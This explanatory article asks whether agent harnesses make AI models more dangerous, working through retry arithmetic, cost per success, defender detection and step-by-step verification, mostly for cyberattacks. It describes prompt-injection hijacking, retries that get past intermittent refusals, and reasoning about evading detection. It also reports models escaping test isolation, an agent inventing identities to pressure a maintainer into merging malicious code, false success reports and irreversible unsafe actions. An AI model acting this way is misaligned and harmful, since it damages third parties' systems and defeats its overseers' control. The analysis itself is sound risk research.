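# Do Agent Harnesses Make Existing AI Models More Dangerous?

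## What an agent harness is and what it is said to add to risk

An agent harness is the software around an artificial-intelligence model that lets the model act. On its own, a large language model such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT series takes in text or images and produces output, usually text. It cannot open a file, run a command or keep notes from one day to the next. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies and sends back the result, repeating this until the work ends. Model and harness together make an agent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards agency, similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Scaffolding, or scaffold, is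 another name for the harness and the usual term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

The distinction between a model and its harness is easy to miss because companies sell them together. A programmer who uses Anthropic's product Claude Code is using a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The word "harness" also has older meanings, which Macedo (2026) tries to distinguish in *What makes a harness a harness*. Software testers use it for the set of scripts that runs a piece of code under controlled conditions. AI researchers often use it for the program that sets a model standard tasks and grades the answers afterwards. An agent harness operates while the model is still working on the task. Macedo's definition requires a loop, tools, some management of the information the model receives, and at least one control that works even if the model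 doesn't follow instructions.

If the harness supplies this much of what an agent can do, a better harness might make an existing model more dangerous without any improvement to the model itself. A harmless example shows where this worry comes from.

### One repair, step by step

Suppose a shop's billing program adds sales tax twice. One of its automatic tests, which runs the billing code on known figures and checks the result against the correct answer, fails. A programmer types "fix the failing test" and goes to lunch.

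The harness assembles a first message to the model from the instruction, a list of the tools the model may request and some standing guidance about the project. The model replies with a request to run the tests, which is only text until the harness acts on it. Joshi (2026), who built one harness and tested ten others, calls this reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. The harness checks the request against its rules, runs the tests and returns the output: expected 107.00, got 114.49. The model requests the file that computes totals, and the harness sends it. The model then requests the deletion of a line, and the harness deletes it. When the harness reruns the tests at the model's request, two fail because refunds depended on the deleted line. The harness returns that result, the model requests a narrower edit, and every test passes. The loop ends when the model's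 next reply describes the change without requesting a tool.

Without a harness, the programmer would have been left with the first edit, which broke refunds. Nothing in the model changed between the bad edit and the good one. The harness returned the failure to the model as text, and the model tried again.

Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop* describes a loop that runs until the model produces output with no tool calls. Under that rule, an agent that never ran the tests would stop in the same way as one that did, and its report would be just as confident. Joshi describes an alternative in which the model must call a special tool to finish, so that the harness can run its own checks before the loop ends. Macedo regards false reports of success as the failure that justifies using a harness, and recommends inspecting the actual state of the files with ordinary code rather than relying on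 instructions to the model. The verifier is whatever judges the result, whether a test, another program, another model or a person.

### The parts

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight parts. The table applies this division to the billing repair.

| Part | What it does | In the billing repair |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Runs the loop, orders the steps and determines when to stop | Repeats until the model asks for no more tools |
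| Context and memory | Selects what the model sees and keeps information between requests or sessions | Sends the failing test's output and the relevant file |
| Tool interfaces | Turn the model's text into actions | Read a file, edit it, run the tests |
| Operational knowledge | Supplies standing instructions and procedures | "Run all the tests before finishing" |
| Sandbox | Sets the technical limits on files, networks and programs within reach | Opens the project folder and nothing else |
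| Permissions | Sort actions into automatic, needing approval and forbidden | Let edits through, hold deletions for the programmer |
| Verification and logging | Checks results and records what happened | Runs the test suite, logs each command |
| Runtime | Handles retries, saved progress and time limits | Resumes after a dropped connection |

The sandbox and the permissions are easy to confuse, but either can fail while the other holds. An agent confined to the project folder can still delete everything in it if the permission rules allow that, and a strict approval rule does not help once a process has escaped the sandbox. Standing instructions are weaker than either because they are only more text for the model to read. Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act as an authorised user) usually enter through the tools, and an outside system that receives a valid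 one will generally treat the agent's command as if it came from the credential's owner.

Gertler and colleagues drew their eight parts from coding agents and leave open how well they fit other kinds of agents. The boundary between harness and model is also blurry. Developers now train models using particular harnesses, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) observes that harnesses tend to get simpler as models take over work that once needed outside software. Some of what a harness adds today may therefore soon be part of the model.

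### The argument in four premises

An early statement of the worry is *The Agency Overhang*, a 2023 forum post. Hobbyists had just begun wrapping GPT-4 in programs such as AutoGPT, which had the model write its own next instructions. The post describes a gap between what models could do in a single quick answer and their poor ability to carry out a plan, and warns that scaffolding might close the gap suddenly. A developer who had tested only the bare model would then have tested the wrong thing. Set out more fully, the argument has four premises:

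1. Present models sometimes succeed at the steps of harmful tasks.
2. A harness can turn occasional success into dependable success.
3. Tools and credentials turn a model's output into effects on real systems.
4. The whole can be put together at a price that attackers, or careless users, will pay.

Suppose a model sometimes succeeds at a task, say in one attempt out of twenty, where an attempt is one run from start to success, failure or exhausted budget. A person who can launch twenty attempts, loses little by the failures and can recognise a success has roughly a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one, provided the attempts fail independently. In this argument, a "moderately reliable" model is one that nobody could trust on a single attempt but that succeeds in some of many attempts.

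An average success rate of one in twenty can also be misleading, because it may describe either a model that occasionally solves each of twenty tasks or a model that always solves one and never the other nineteen. Extra attempts help only in the first case. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 real programming problems and found that none of the agents solved some of the problems.

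The best evidence that models can already do some of the harmful steps comes from simulations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attacks, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Its agents got further when they were allowed to process more text. On AISI's narrower tasks, the longest of which takes a human 12 hours, AISI found success rates near 100 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main objection is that test results do not reliably predict what a system does in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the evaluation gap. That is true, but tests can understate what models can do as well as overstate it. AISI reports that modest limits on computing cause such understatement on cyber tasks.

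The premise about dependable success is more contested. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher's post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, argues that the ability to find unknown software flaws lies in the harness as well as in the most advanced models. It reports finding such flaws with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which the same model scored 2 per cent in one coding harness and 12 per cent in another. The objection is that no harness can draw out an ability the model lacks. In a small test in *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model attempted ten repair tasks under three set-ups and solved none in 30 submissions, even with retries. Ten tasks and one small model settle little about larger models, but they do show that retries cannot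 help when the success rate is zero.

Nobody disputes that tools have effects, but the third premise is open to the objection that harnesses also contain safeguards. According to Gertler and colleagues, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could cut its models' tendency to attack systems outside a test's scope more than 100-fold compared with the research set-up, though only on one evaluation. A harness can therefore lower risk, and the premise holds only for harnesses whose safeguards are missing or poor, which seem to be common. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark of 128 sandboxed cases, found safety failures in all 14 pairings of model and harness, and the models' safety ranking changed with the harness.

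Sources disagree about whether agents make attacks cheaper. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar recounts how the security company AISLE used a small, cheap model to reproduce the discovery of a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system for under $100. AISLE has a commercial interest in the idea that the system matters more than the model. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester*, Bowley calculates from AISI's simulated attack that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, faster and more reliably. Costs also rise steeply with the length of the task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens (word fragments, the unit in which developers charge for text) on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions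 on a week's task. Bowley's comparison matters most for an attacker who could hire the expert, but many could not, and an expert can refuse.

### Three things "amplify" can mean

People who say that a harness amplifies a model may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

People who say a harness adds risk may mean that the model succeeds more often at the same task. For example, a billing agent might go from fixing a tax bug in one of twenty attempts to fixing it in twelve. Most published comparisons of harnesses measure this kind of improvement.

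They may mean success at longer or harder tasks that the model would not complete in a single reply, however often anyone asked. Researchers track this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest how this might happen without any change to the model. An agent could write a script that isolates tests from one another, keep it, and use it in later rounds to check repairs that it could not check before. On their account, the model still limits what the agent can do, and rewriting the harness only brings the agent closer to that limit. They designed an experiment to test this hypothesis but did not run it.

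Or they may mean that the same output has larger consequences. A command to delete a customer table is only text in a chat window, but it deletes the table if the model has a database tool and an administrator's credential. The model is no smarter or more accurate than before, and its benchmark scores need not change. This kind of amplification will therefore remain even if harnesses one day stop raising success rates because models have learned to do the same things without them.

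### Three routes to harm

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an agent to do damage. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The harness may matter even before the agent uses any tools, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots. Misuse also includes hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads while doing legitimate work, and the agent's owner never learns who was directing it.

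An agent can do harm without anyone intending it, for example by misreading a path and emptying the wrong folder. The *International AI Safety Report* regards agents as riskier than chatbots in this respect because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. A good harness has checks that catch mistakes a bare model would have let through, but its record of catching them also encourages people to hand over more work and watch it less.

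The remaining risk is that an agent works competently toward a goal nobody intended, or by means nobody would have allowed. NIST lists this separately from attacks, since a model that no one has tampered with can still pursue "misaligned objectives". In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during internal security tests and compromised other organisations' systems. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes another case, which AISI disclosed the following month. During a cyber test, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Better checks and more retries might not have helped in such a case, because they make whatever the agent is attempting more likely to work.

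## What repeated attempts gain and what they cost

Restarting a failed job is about the simplest thing a harness can do, and on paper it is enough to turn a poor agent into a dependable one. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and so fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that one failure leaves the odds of the next attempt unchanged, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

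1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.05, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and 60 attempts give 95 per cent. Every 14 or so further attempts halve the chance that every attempt has failed.

The formula usually gives an upper estimate, because it assumes that someone will recognise the success and that attempts are independent. Real attempts are seldom fully independent. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction will tend to misread it again on a fresh start, and a target gets harder if its owner repairs something between attempts.

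### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula describes a single task, whereas benchmarks report averages over many. An agent could average a 5 per cent success rate per attempt on each of three sets of tasks. In the first, every task has p = 0.05. In the second, p is spread evenly between 0 and 0.10. In the third, half the tasks have p = 0.10 and the agent can't do the other half.

| Attempts at each task | Every task at 0.05 | Spread evenly from 0 to 0.10 | Half at 0.10, half at 0 |
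|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 58% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 84% | just under 50% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 95% | just under 50% |

The agent does about equally well on all three sets after five attempts, but after 200 it has solved nearly all of one set and only half of another.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at sets of mathematics and coding problems, and the share solved rose much more slowly than the retry formula would suggest. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained why, using results on 128 mathematics problems and another team's data from repeatedly giving several models 159 harmful prompts. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate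 fell more slowly because a few tasks had tiny success rates, and after many attempts those tasks accounted for nearly all the remaining failures. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so its average did not slow in this way.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates how many more attempts it takes to reduce the remaining failures. If the failure rate after n attempts shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts. That is twice as many when α = 1, which is roughly how the evenly spread column behaves after the early attempts, and four times as many when α = 0.5.

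The slow average is less reassuring than it looks, because few attackers need to succeed at everything on a list. An attacker with one target cares about p for that target, and one with a thousand possible targets can drop the hard ones. Tests with few attempts are also bad at finding low values of p. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, which rules out lucky one-offs. That is sensible for comparing models, but a lucky one-off is all that someone running a retry loop is hoping for. At p = 0.05, all five attempts fail 77 per cent of the time, so a task that looks impossible in such a test may only need more attempts.

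Refusals that happen only some of the time lower p just as errors do, and a retry loop can make up for them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined a cyber task, and that a few repeat attempts got past this. But retrying can't make up for a safeguard that works every time. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of their attempts at Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges.

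### Many short attempts or one long one

A user with a budget of 50 million tokens can run ten attempts of 5 million each or a single attempt of 50 million. Parallel attempts don't share what they find. One long attempt keeps a record of what has failed, as in the billing repair, where the first edit failed and led to a narrower one. The retry formula covers only parallel attempts. Lengthening an attempt changes p itself, and can raise it above zero on a task that no short attempt could finish.

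McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They used the same simple harness throughout and made ten attempts per task. In half of those attempts, the harness told the model whether each answer was right. The researchers then calculated, for the same total number of tokens, how often one long attempt would have succeeded and how often at least one of ten short attempts would have.

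Averaged over the models, ten short attempts did better than one long attempt on every benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, success rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs, it rose only from 67 to 70 per cent, and the short attempts did better only once the total budget passed about 23 million tokens. Below that, each short attempt ran out of tokens before making much progress. Ten fresh starts give ten chances of having the one good idea an exam question needs, but they help less with a software repair, which needs a long series of steps in the right order.

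The comparison favors the short attempts because it counts any correct result among the ten, without requiring a way to identify it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which tested ten models, found that the difficulty of identifying the correct result was the main limit on running attempts in parallel, while the gains from longer attempts leveled off. On all five benchmarks, newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On a set of 12 FrontierMath problems, three of the more recent models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues did not include cyberattacks in this part of the study, so it provides only indirect evidence about them.

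Other experiments suggest that the best policy lies between one long attempt and many short ones. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), agents tried to improve engineering designs under a fixed budget of 256 steps. A single chain of 256 steps scored best, but splitting the budget into four chains lowered the score by only about 1 per cent, and splitting it into sixteen lowered it by 9 per cent. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving throughout. Past a certain length, though, a fresh attempt gained more than extending the old one. A harness can use this by ending each attempt at about the point where a new one would gain more.

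A harness can also reuse the good part of a failed attempt. The harness in *SPROUT* (2026) has a model review failed attempts, choose promising points in them and restart from there with written advice. On a set of software tasks, one restart raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 46 to 68 per cent. Four restarts raised it to 75 per cent, but 32 restarts raised it only to 78 per cent and used more than three times as many tokens as four. Several rounds of review with fewer restarts in each scored higher and used fewer tokens.

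### What AISI found with larger budgets

For cyberattacks, the best evidence concerns longer attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study by the institute and Irregular, an AI security company. Each tested models on a selection of its own unpublished cyber tasks, with far larger budgets than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns of the loop at Irregular. No model can take in 50 million tokens at once, so the harness had to condense the record during the attempt. When the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, AISI's agents solved about another 8 per cent of the tasks.

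The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt to about 14 hours with 50 million, without any improvement to the models themselves. The 14-hour figure is imprecise and partly extrapolated from shorter tasks. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that only six tasks take eight hours or more. The direction of the change is easier to trust, since a tight budget cuts off long tasks before short ones.

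AISI's cyber range provides a more direct test. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours for its 32-step attack, and AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on the range were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had stalled early and its Mythos Preview had levelled off near the end of the attack.

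Every attempt on the range is at the same task, so the retry formula applies without the problem with averages. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* records three complete attacks in ten attempts. If the true success rate is 0.3 and the attempts are independent, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one complete attack. A later version of the model completed six in ten. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed one in ten (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the same assumptions, 22 attempts at that rate would give a 90 per cent chance. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. One success in ten is compatible with a rate below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

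AISI could not separate the harness's contribution to these gains from the model's with any precision. Older models in the same type of harness did gain from larger budgets, but newer ones gained more. The same increase in budget raised one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' from 2 hours to 14. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mostly used the extra budget to solve harder tasks, and to solve them more consistently. The harness lets a model keep working, but how much that achieves depends on the model. The same retry loop therefore becomes more useful with each new model, though this doesn't mean that any model becomes dangerous with enough retries.

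Outside cyberattacks, longer attempts help on some tasks but not others. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 per cent, according to AISI. Larger budgets added little. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16 to 30 million tokens and gained 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, longer attempts made almost no difference. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work by running something, which is possible when testing an exploit but usually not when giving medical advice.

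### What one success costs

The main objection to all this is that each further gain takes more tokens. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, gaining them takes an extra 2.5 million tokens when the budget is 2.5 million, and an extra 25 million when it is 25 million.

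AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. If every attempt used its whole budget, the short attempts would take 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million. An attacker trying to save tokens would therefore run many short attempts and use long ones only for tasks that no short attempt can finish. The average success rate doesn't show how many such tasks there are.

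Tokens alone also leave out the work of looking at what comes back. A more useful quantity is the cost per success:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

The cost is divided by p because a success takes 1/p attempts on average. With attempts at $10 each and p = 0.05, a success costs an average of $200. If a person must also review every result for $100, the average rises to $2,200, of which $2,000 is for review. An unlucky user will pay more. Someone who wants to be 95 per cent sure of a success needs about 60 attempts, which cost about $600 without review and $6,600 with it. A cheap automatic check that throws out most failures before a person reviews them brings the total closer to the cost without review.

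AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week project in which several models looked for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's own cloud system. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. The main burden was the staff time spent reading the reports. Having a model review the source code took the least effort to start and produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical", but many were harmless, and only experienced engineers could tell which. As a result, this method took more staff time than any other. An attacker has less of this work to do, since they can discard any exploit that doesn't work.

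The $10 in the example is about what an average attempt cost AISI under the 50-million-token limit, and no attempt cost as much as $60. At Irregular, attempts ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* works out the cost per success for two of its challenges, counting only the cost of the attempts. On a challenge involving misused cryptography, the model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On the other, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16 per cent of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

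Those totals depend on when the harness stops an attempt. In the network challenge, a successful attempt cost $7.15 on average because it ended when the model reached its goal, while failures ran to the limit. If nearly all the successes cost less than $10, stopping every attempt at $10 would cut the cost per success from $965 to less than $250, with no change to the model. Stopping too early also wastes money, because it cuts off attempts that might have succeeded. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first fell and then rose as they raised the budget.

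Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, up to $2.10 for each Cybench challenge, then used the same records to work out what it would have solved with $0.80. The larger allowance raised its success rate from 76 to 86 per cent and its average cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. The additional solutions cost about $4.60 each, more than four times as much as the earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94 per cent at $1.16 each, so the cheaper model saved little, if any, money here, and paying for a better model can be a substitute for paying for more attempts.

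Falling prices weaken the objection. AISI compared open-weight models with closed models of similar ability that had come out four to seven months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a factor of about 45. When each doubling of the budget buys the same gain, a price cut of that size pays for five more doublings. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 on the 32-step range, where a full 100-million-token attempt cost $1.19 with DeepSeek and about $85 with Opus, and a low price per attempt helps little if p is close to zero.

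These dollar figures don't include the skill needed to build and run the harness. An attacker who can't reproduce the evaluators' set-up will pay more per success, as Irregular concedes, and one who has invested in good tools may pay less. Still, a few hundred dollars would do little to deter a criminal who expects to extort thousands. At these prices, the objection that repeated attempts are too expensive applies mainly to the longest tasks and to those where a person has to check every result.

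### When someone notices the failures

Besides costing money, a failed attempt can expose the attacker. If nobody is monitoring the targets, an attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If every target has an alarm, the number of attempts matters much less.

Suppose that a defender notices each failed attempt with probability d, and that the attack ends as soon as the defender notices. Let S be the attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is then back where they started. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

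S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success (p = 0.05) and the defender notices 2 per cent of failures, the attacker has a 72 per cent chance of getting in before being noticed. If the defender notices 20 per cent of failures, the chance drops to 21 per cent. The odds are even when the defender notices a little over 5 per cent of failures. The formula already assumes unlimited attempts, so allowing more retries can't improve these odds, but a higher success rate can. An attacker that succeeds on half its attempts has an 83 per cent chance of getting in first, even if the defender notices 20 per cent of failures.

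Agents that look equally good on price can also differ in how likely they are to be detected. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made about 21 tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 145 with the larger allowance. The difference hardly mattered there because nobody was watching. But if a defender had a one-in-200 chance of noticing each call, they would notice about 10 per cent of attempts with 21 calls and about 52 per cent of those with 145. Making attempts longer raises p, but it also leaves more traces for a defender to notice.

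AISI's ranges don't measure any of this. They contain no active defenders, and AISI notes that models aren't penalised for actions that would set off an alert. The success rates that UK AISI and CAISI report for the best closed models, six and seven complete attacks in ten, are therefore for d = 0 and apply to a small, badly defended network that the attacker has already entered. AISI has said it will add monitoring and active responses to future ranges.

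Experiments that do include a defender suggest that d can be substantial. In *ZERO-APT* (2026), attacks succeeded less often as the defending system's detection rate rose from about 3 to 49 per cent. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker told to be stealthy still scanned ports and guessed passwords so noisily that an AI defender readily detected it. According to the paper, this noise probably makes the defender look better than it would against a quieter attacker.

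The test on AISI's cloud system is closer to ordinary conditions, because the test copy had the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alerting product flagged nothing the autonomous agent did. AISI reports that a more advanced system flagged some of the agent's actions, including repeated attempts to take on credentials. So d may be close to zero on a network with poor monitoring. On a better-monitored network, d may rise with each failure, because repetition is a warning sign. If it does, the formula would overstate the attacker's chances, because it keeps d fixed.

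Giving defenders' agents more attempts may not help them much. When Kassianik and colleagues had agents investigate recorded break-ins, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's allowance raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent. Success depended more on choosing the right searches than on making many. The recordings are old and public, and some models could answer questions about them without looking at the evidence, so the absolute scores are somewhat suspect.

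How much detection matters also depends on the attacker's goal. Irregular distinguishes an attack on one sensitive system, where a single failure may alert the defender or close the way in, from a campaign against many systems by someone who doesn't care which ones they breach. With a 21 per cent chance at each target, an attacker who moves on after every detection has about a 90 per cent chance of breaking into at least one of ten, provided that the targets don't warn one another. Some attempts never touch the victim's network. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail ten thousand times in private, and the victim has nothing to detect until the attacker uses a working exploit against them.

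## How verification makes long tasks dependable

Restarting a failed job throws away the steps the agent got right, which may be nearly all of them on a long job. A harness that checks each step as the agent finishes it can have the agent redo only the faulty steps.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 20 come out right is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent. If a check catches every error and the agent gets up to three tries at each step, a step fails only when all three go wrong, which happens one time in a thousand. The chance of finishing correctly rises to 0.999^20, or 98 per cent, and the task takes about 22 tries on average instead of 20. If only the finished result could be checked, the agent would need up to about 30 complete attempts to have the same chance.

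A weaker check helps much less. If it misses one error in five, each try has a 90 per cent chance of being right, an 8 per cent chance of being wrong and caught, and a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and accepted. With three tries, the chance of getting a step right is

0.9 × (1 + 0.08 + 0.08²) ≈ 0.978

and 0.978^20 is about 64 per cent.

| Check on each step | Tries allowed per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
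|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12% |
| Catches every error | 3 | 98% |
| Misses one error in five | 3 | 64% |
| Misses one error in five | Unlimited | 64% |
| Catches every error but rejects one correct step in ten | 3 | 87% |
| Catches every error but rejects one correct step in ten | 5 | over 99% |

Extra tries make up for a check that rejects correct steps, but not for one that accepts errors, because an accepted error becomes part of the work. With unlimited tries, the share of accepted answers that are correct settles at a value called the check's precision. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 144 pairings of a model that solved problems with a model that checked the answers. Precision predicted how much the checking would help, and did so better with ten tries than with three.

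### How real agents depart from the calculation

The calculation assumes that an error on one step doesn't make the next error more likely, but for real agents it does. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 records of agents at work, most of them with every step marked right or wrong. In software repair, 3 per cent of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40 per cent of steps after a wrong one. For tasks in a computer terminal, the figures were 5 and 58 per cent. Because errors cluster, an agent has a better chance of an error-free run than its average error rate suggests. But catching the first error also helps more than the calculation implies, because it prevents some of the later ones.

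One wrong step does not always ruin the result either. In the same records, agents went on to solve 72 per cent of the software tasks on which they had made a mistake, but only 19 per cent of the terminal tasks. The software agents were no better at noticing their mistakes. They failed to catch the error through their own reasoning in 76 per cent of cases, and recovered because of a failing test or an error message. Rahman and colleagues concluded that recovery depends on such feedback and not on the harness. But the four harnesses they compared had not all worked on the same tasks, so the effect of the harness is hard to separate from that of the tasks. A harness can also add feedback where a task provides none.

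Many steps can't be undone. An agent can rerun a test, but it can't unsend an email or restore a file after deleting the only copy. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their records, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some came from runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. An intruder likewise can't undo a step that sets off an alarm. A harness can avoid some of these problems by checking a proposed command before running it, but often nobody can tell whether a command works until it has run.

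### Why checking is often easier than doing

Checking the steps of a task is useful because it is often much easier than doing them. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to solve because the solver has to try many numbers, while anyone can check a completed grid by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. Similarly, finding a route that visits every town on a map once and returns to the start may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed route means following it once. In experiments on routes of this kind, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that language models could learn to recognise a valid route without being able to produce one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that anything that can check answers can also be used to find them, by proposing candidates and testing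 each one, which is how a retry loop works.

For some tasks, checking an answer takes as long as producing it, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's extreme example is a new diet, which anyone can invent in a sentence but researchers would need years to test. People can make checking faster by preparing for it in advance. Reading someone else's program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a good set of tests gives an answer in seconds and can be reused on every later attempt.

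### From running the result to self-review

The strongest check is usually to use the result for its purpose. To check the billing repair, a programmer could run yesterday's orders through the program and compare the totals with the amounts customers should have paid. An attacker can likewise run an exploit against the target system and see whether it gives access.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of this feedback matters when the model stays the same. Lin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 600 office tasks, such as updating sales records, using a method that revises an agent's instructions between attempts. The agent completed 31.8 per cent of the tasks when the method had to judge success from what it could observe during the task, and 42.6 per cent when it received the benchmark's own scores, which are based on the final state of the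 applications. Few real users have a perfect score to consult, so 42.6 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Lin and colleagues' own method, in which an evaluator opens files and inspects the state of the applications, reached 37.0 per cent without seeing the scores, and 34.3 per cent when the evaluator could not make those inspections.

Tests come next, since they check the result only on chosen cases. The billing tests caught the broken refunds only because someone had written a test for refunds.

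When nobody has written a test, the harness can ask a separate model to act as a critic and look for errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and that in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Lu and colleagues found, across nine sets of problems, that checking helped most when the critic came from a different model family. It helped less when the two models' answers were more alike. The gains were largest on logic and mathematics problems.

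General-purpose critics also struggle to find where a long task went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each record, and the best model found it in 27 per cent of the software runs and 32 per cent of the terminal runs. They then trained a critic with only 4 billion parameters. Using it to choose among several attempts at each task on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. On repairs to real software, the rate rose only from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent. The agents' own models had not changed, but the critic had to be trained, so the gains did not come entirely from adding software to existing models.

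Voting is a way to check answers without a critic. The harness asks the model the same question several times and accepts the most common answer. This works when the wrong answers differ from one another, but fails when the model often gives the same wrong answer. The harness also has to be able to compare the answers, which makes voting harder to use on code, because two correct programs rarely match line for line.

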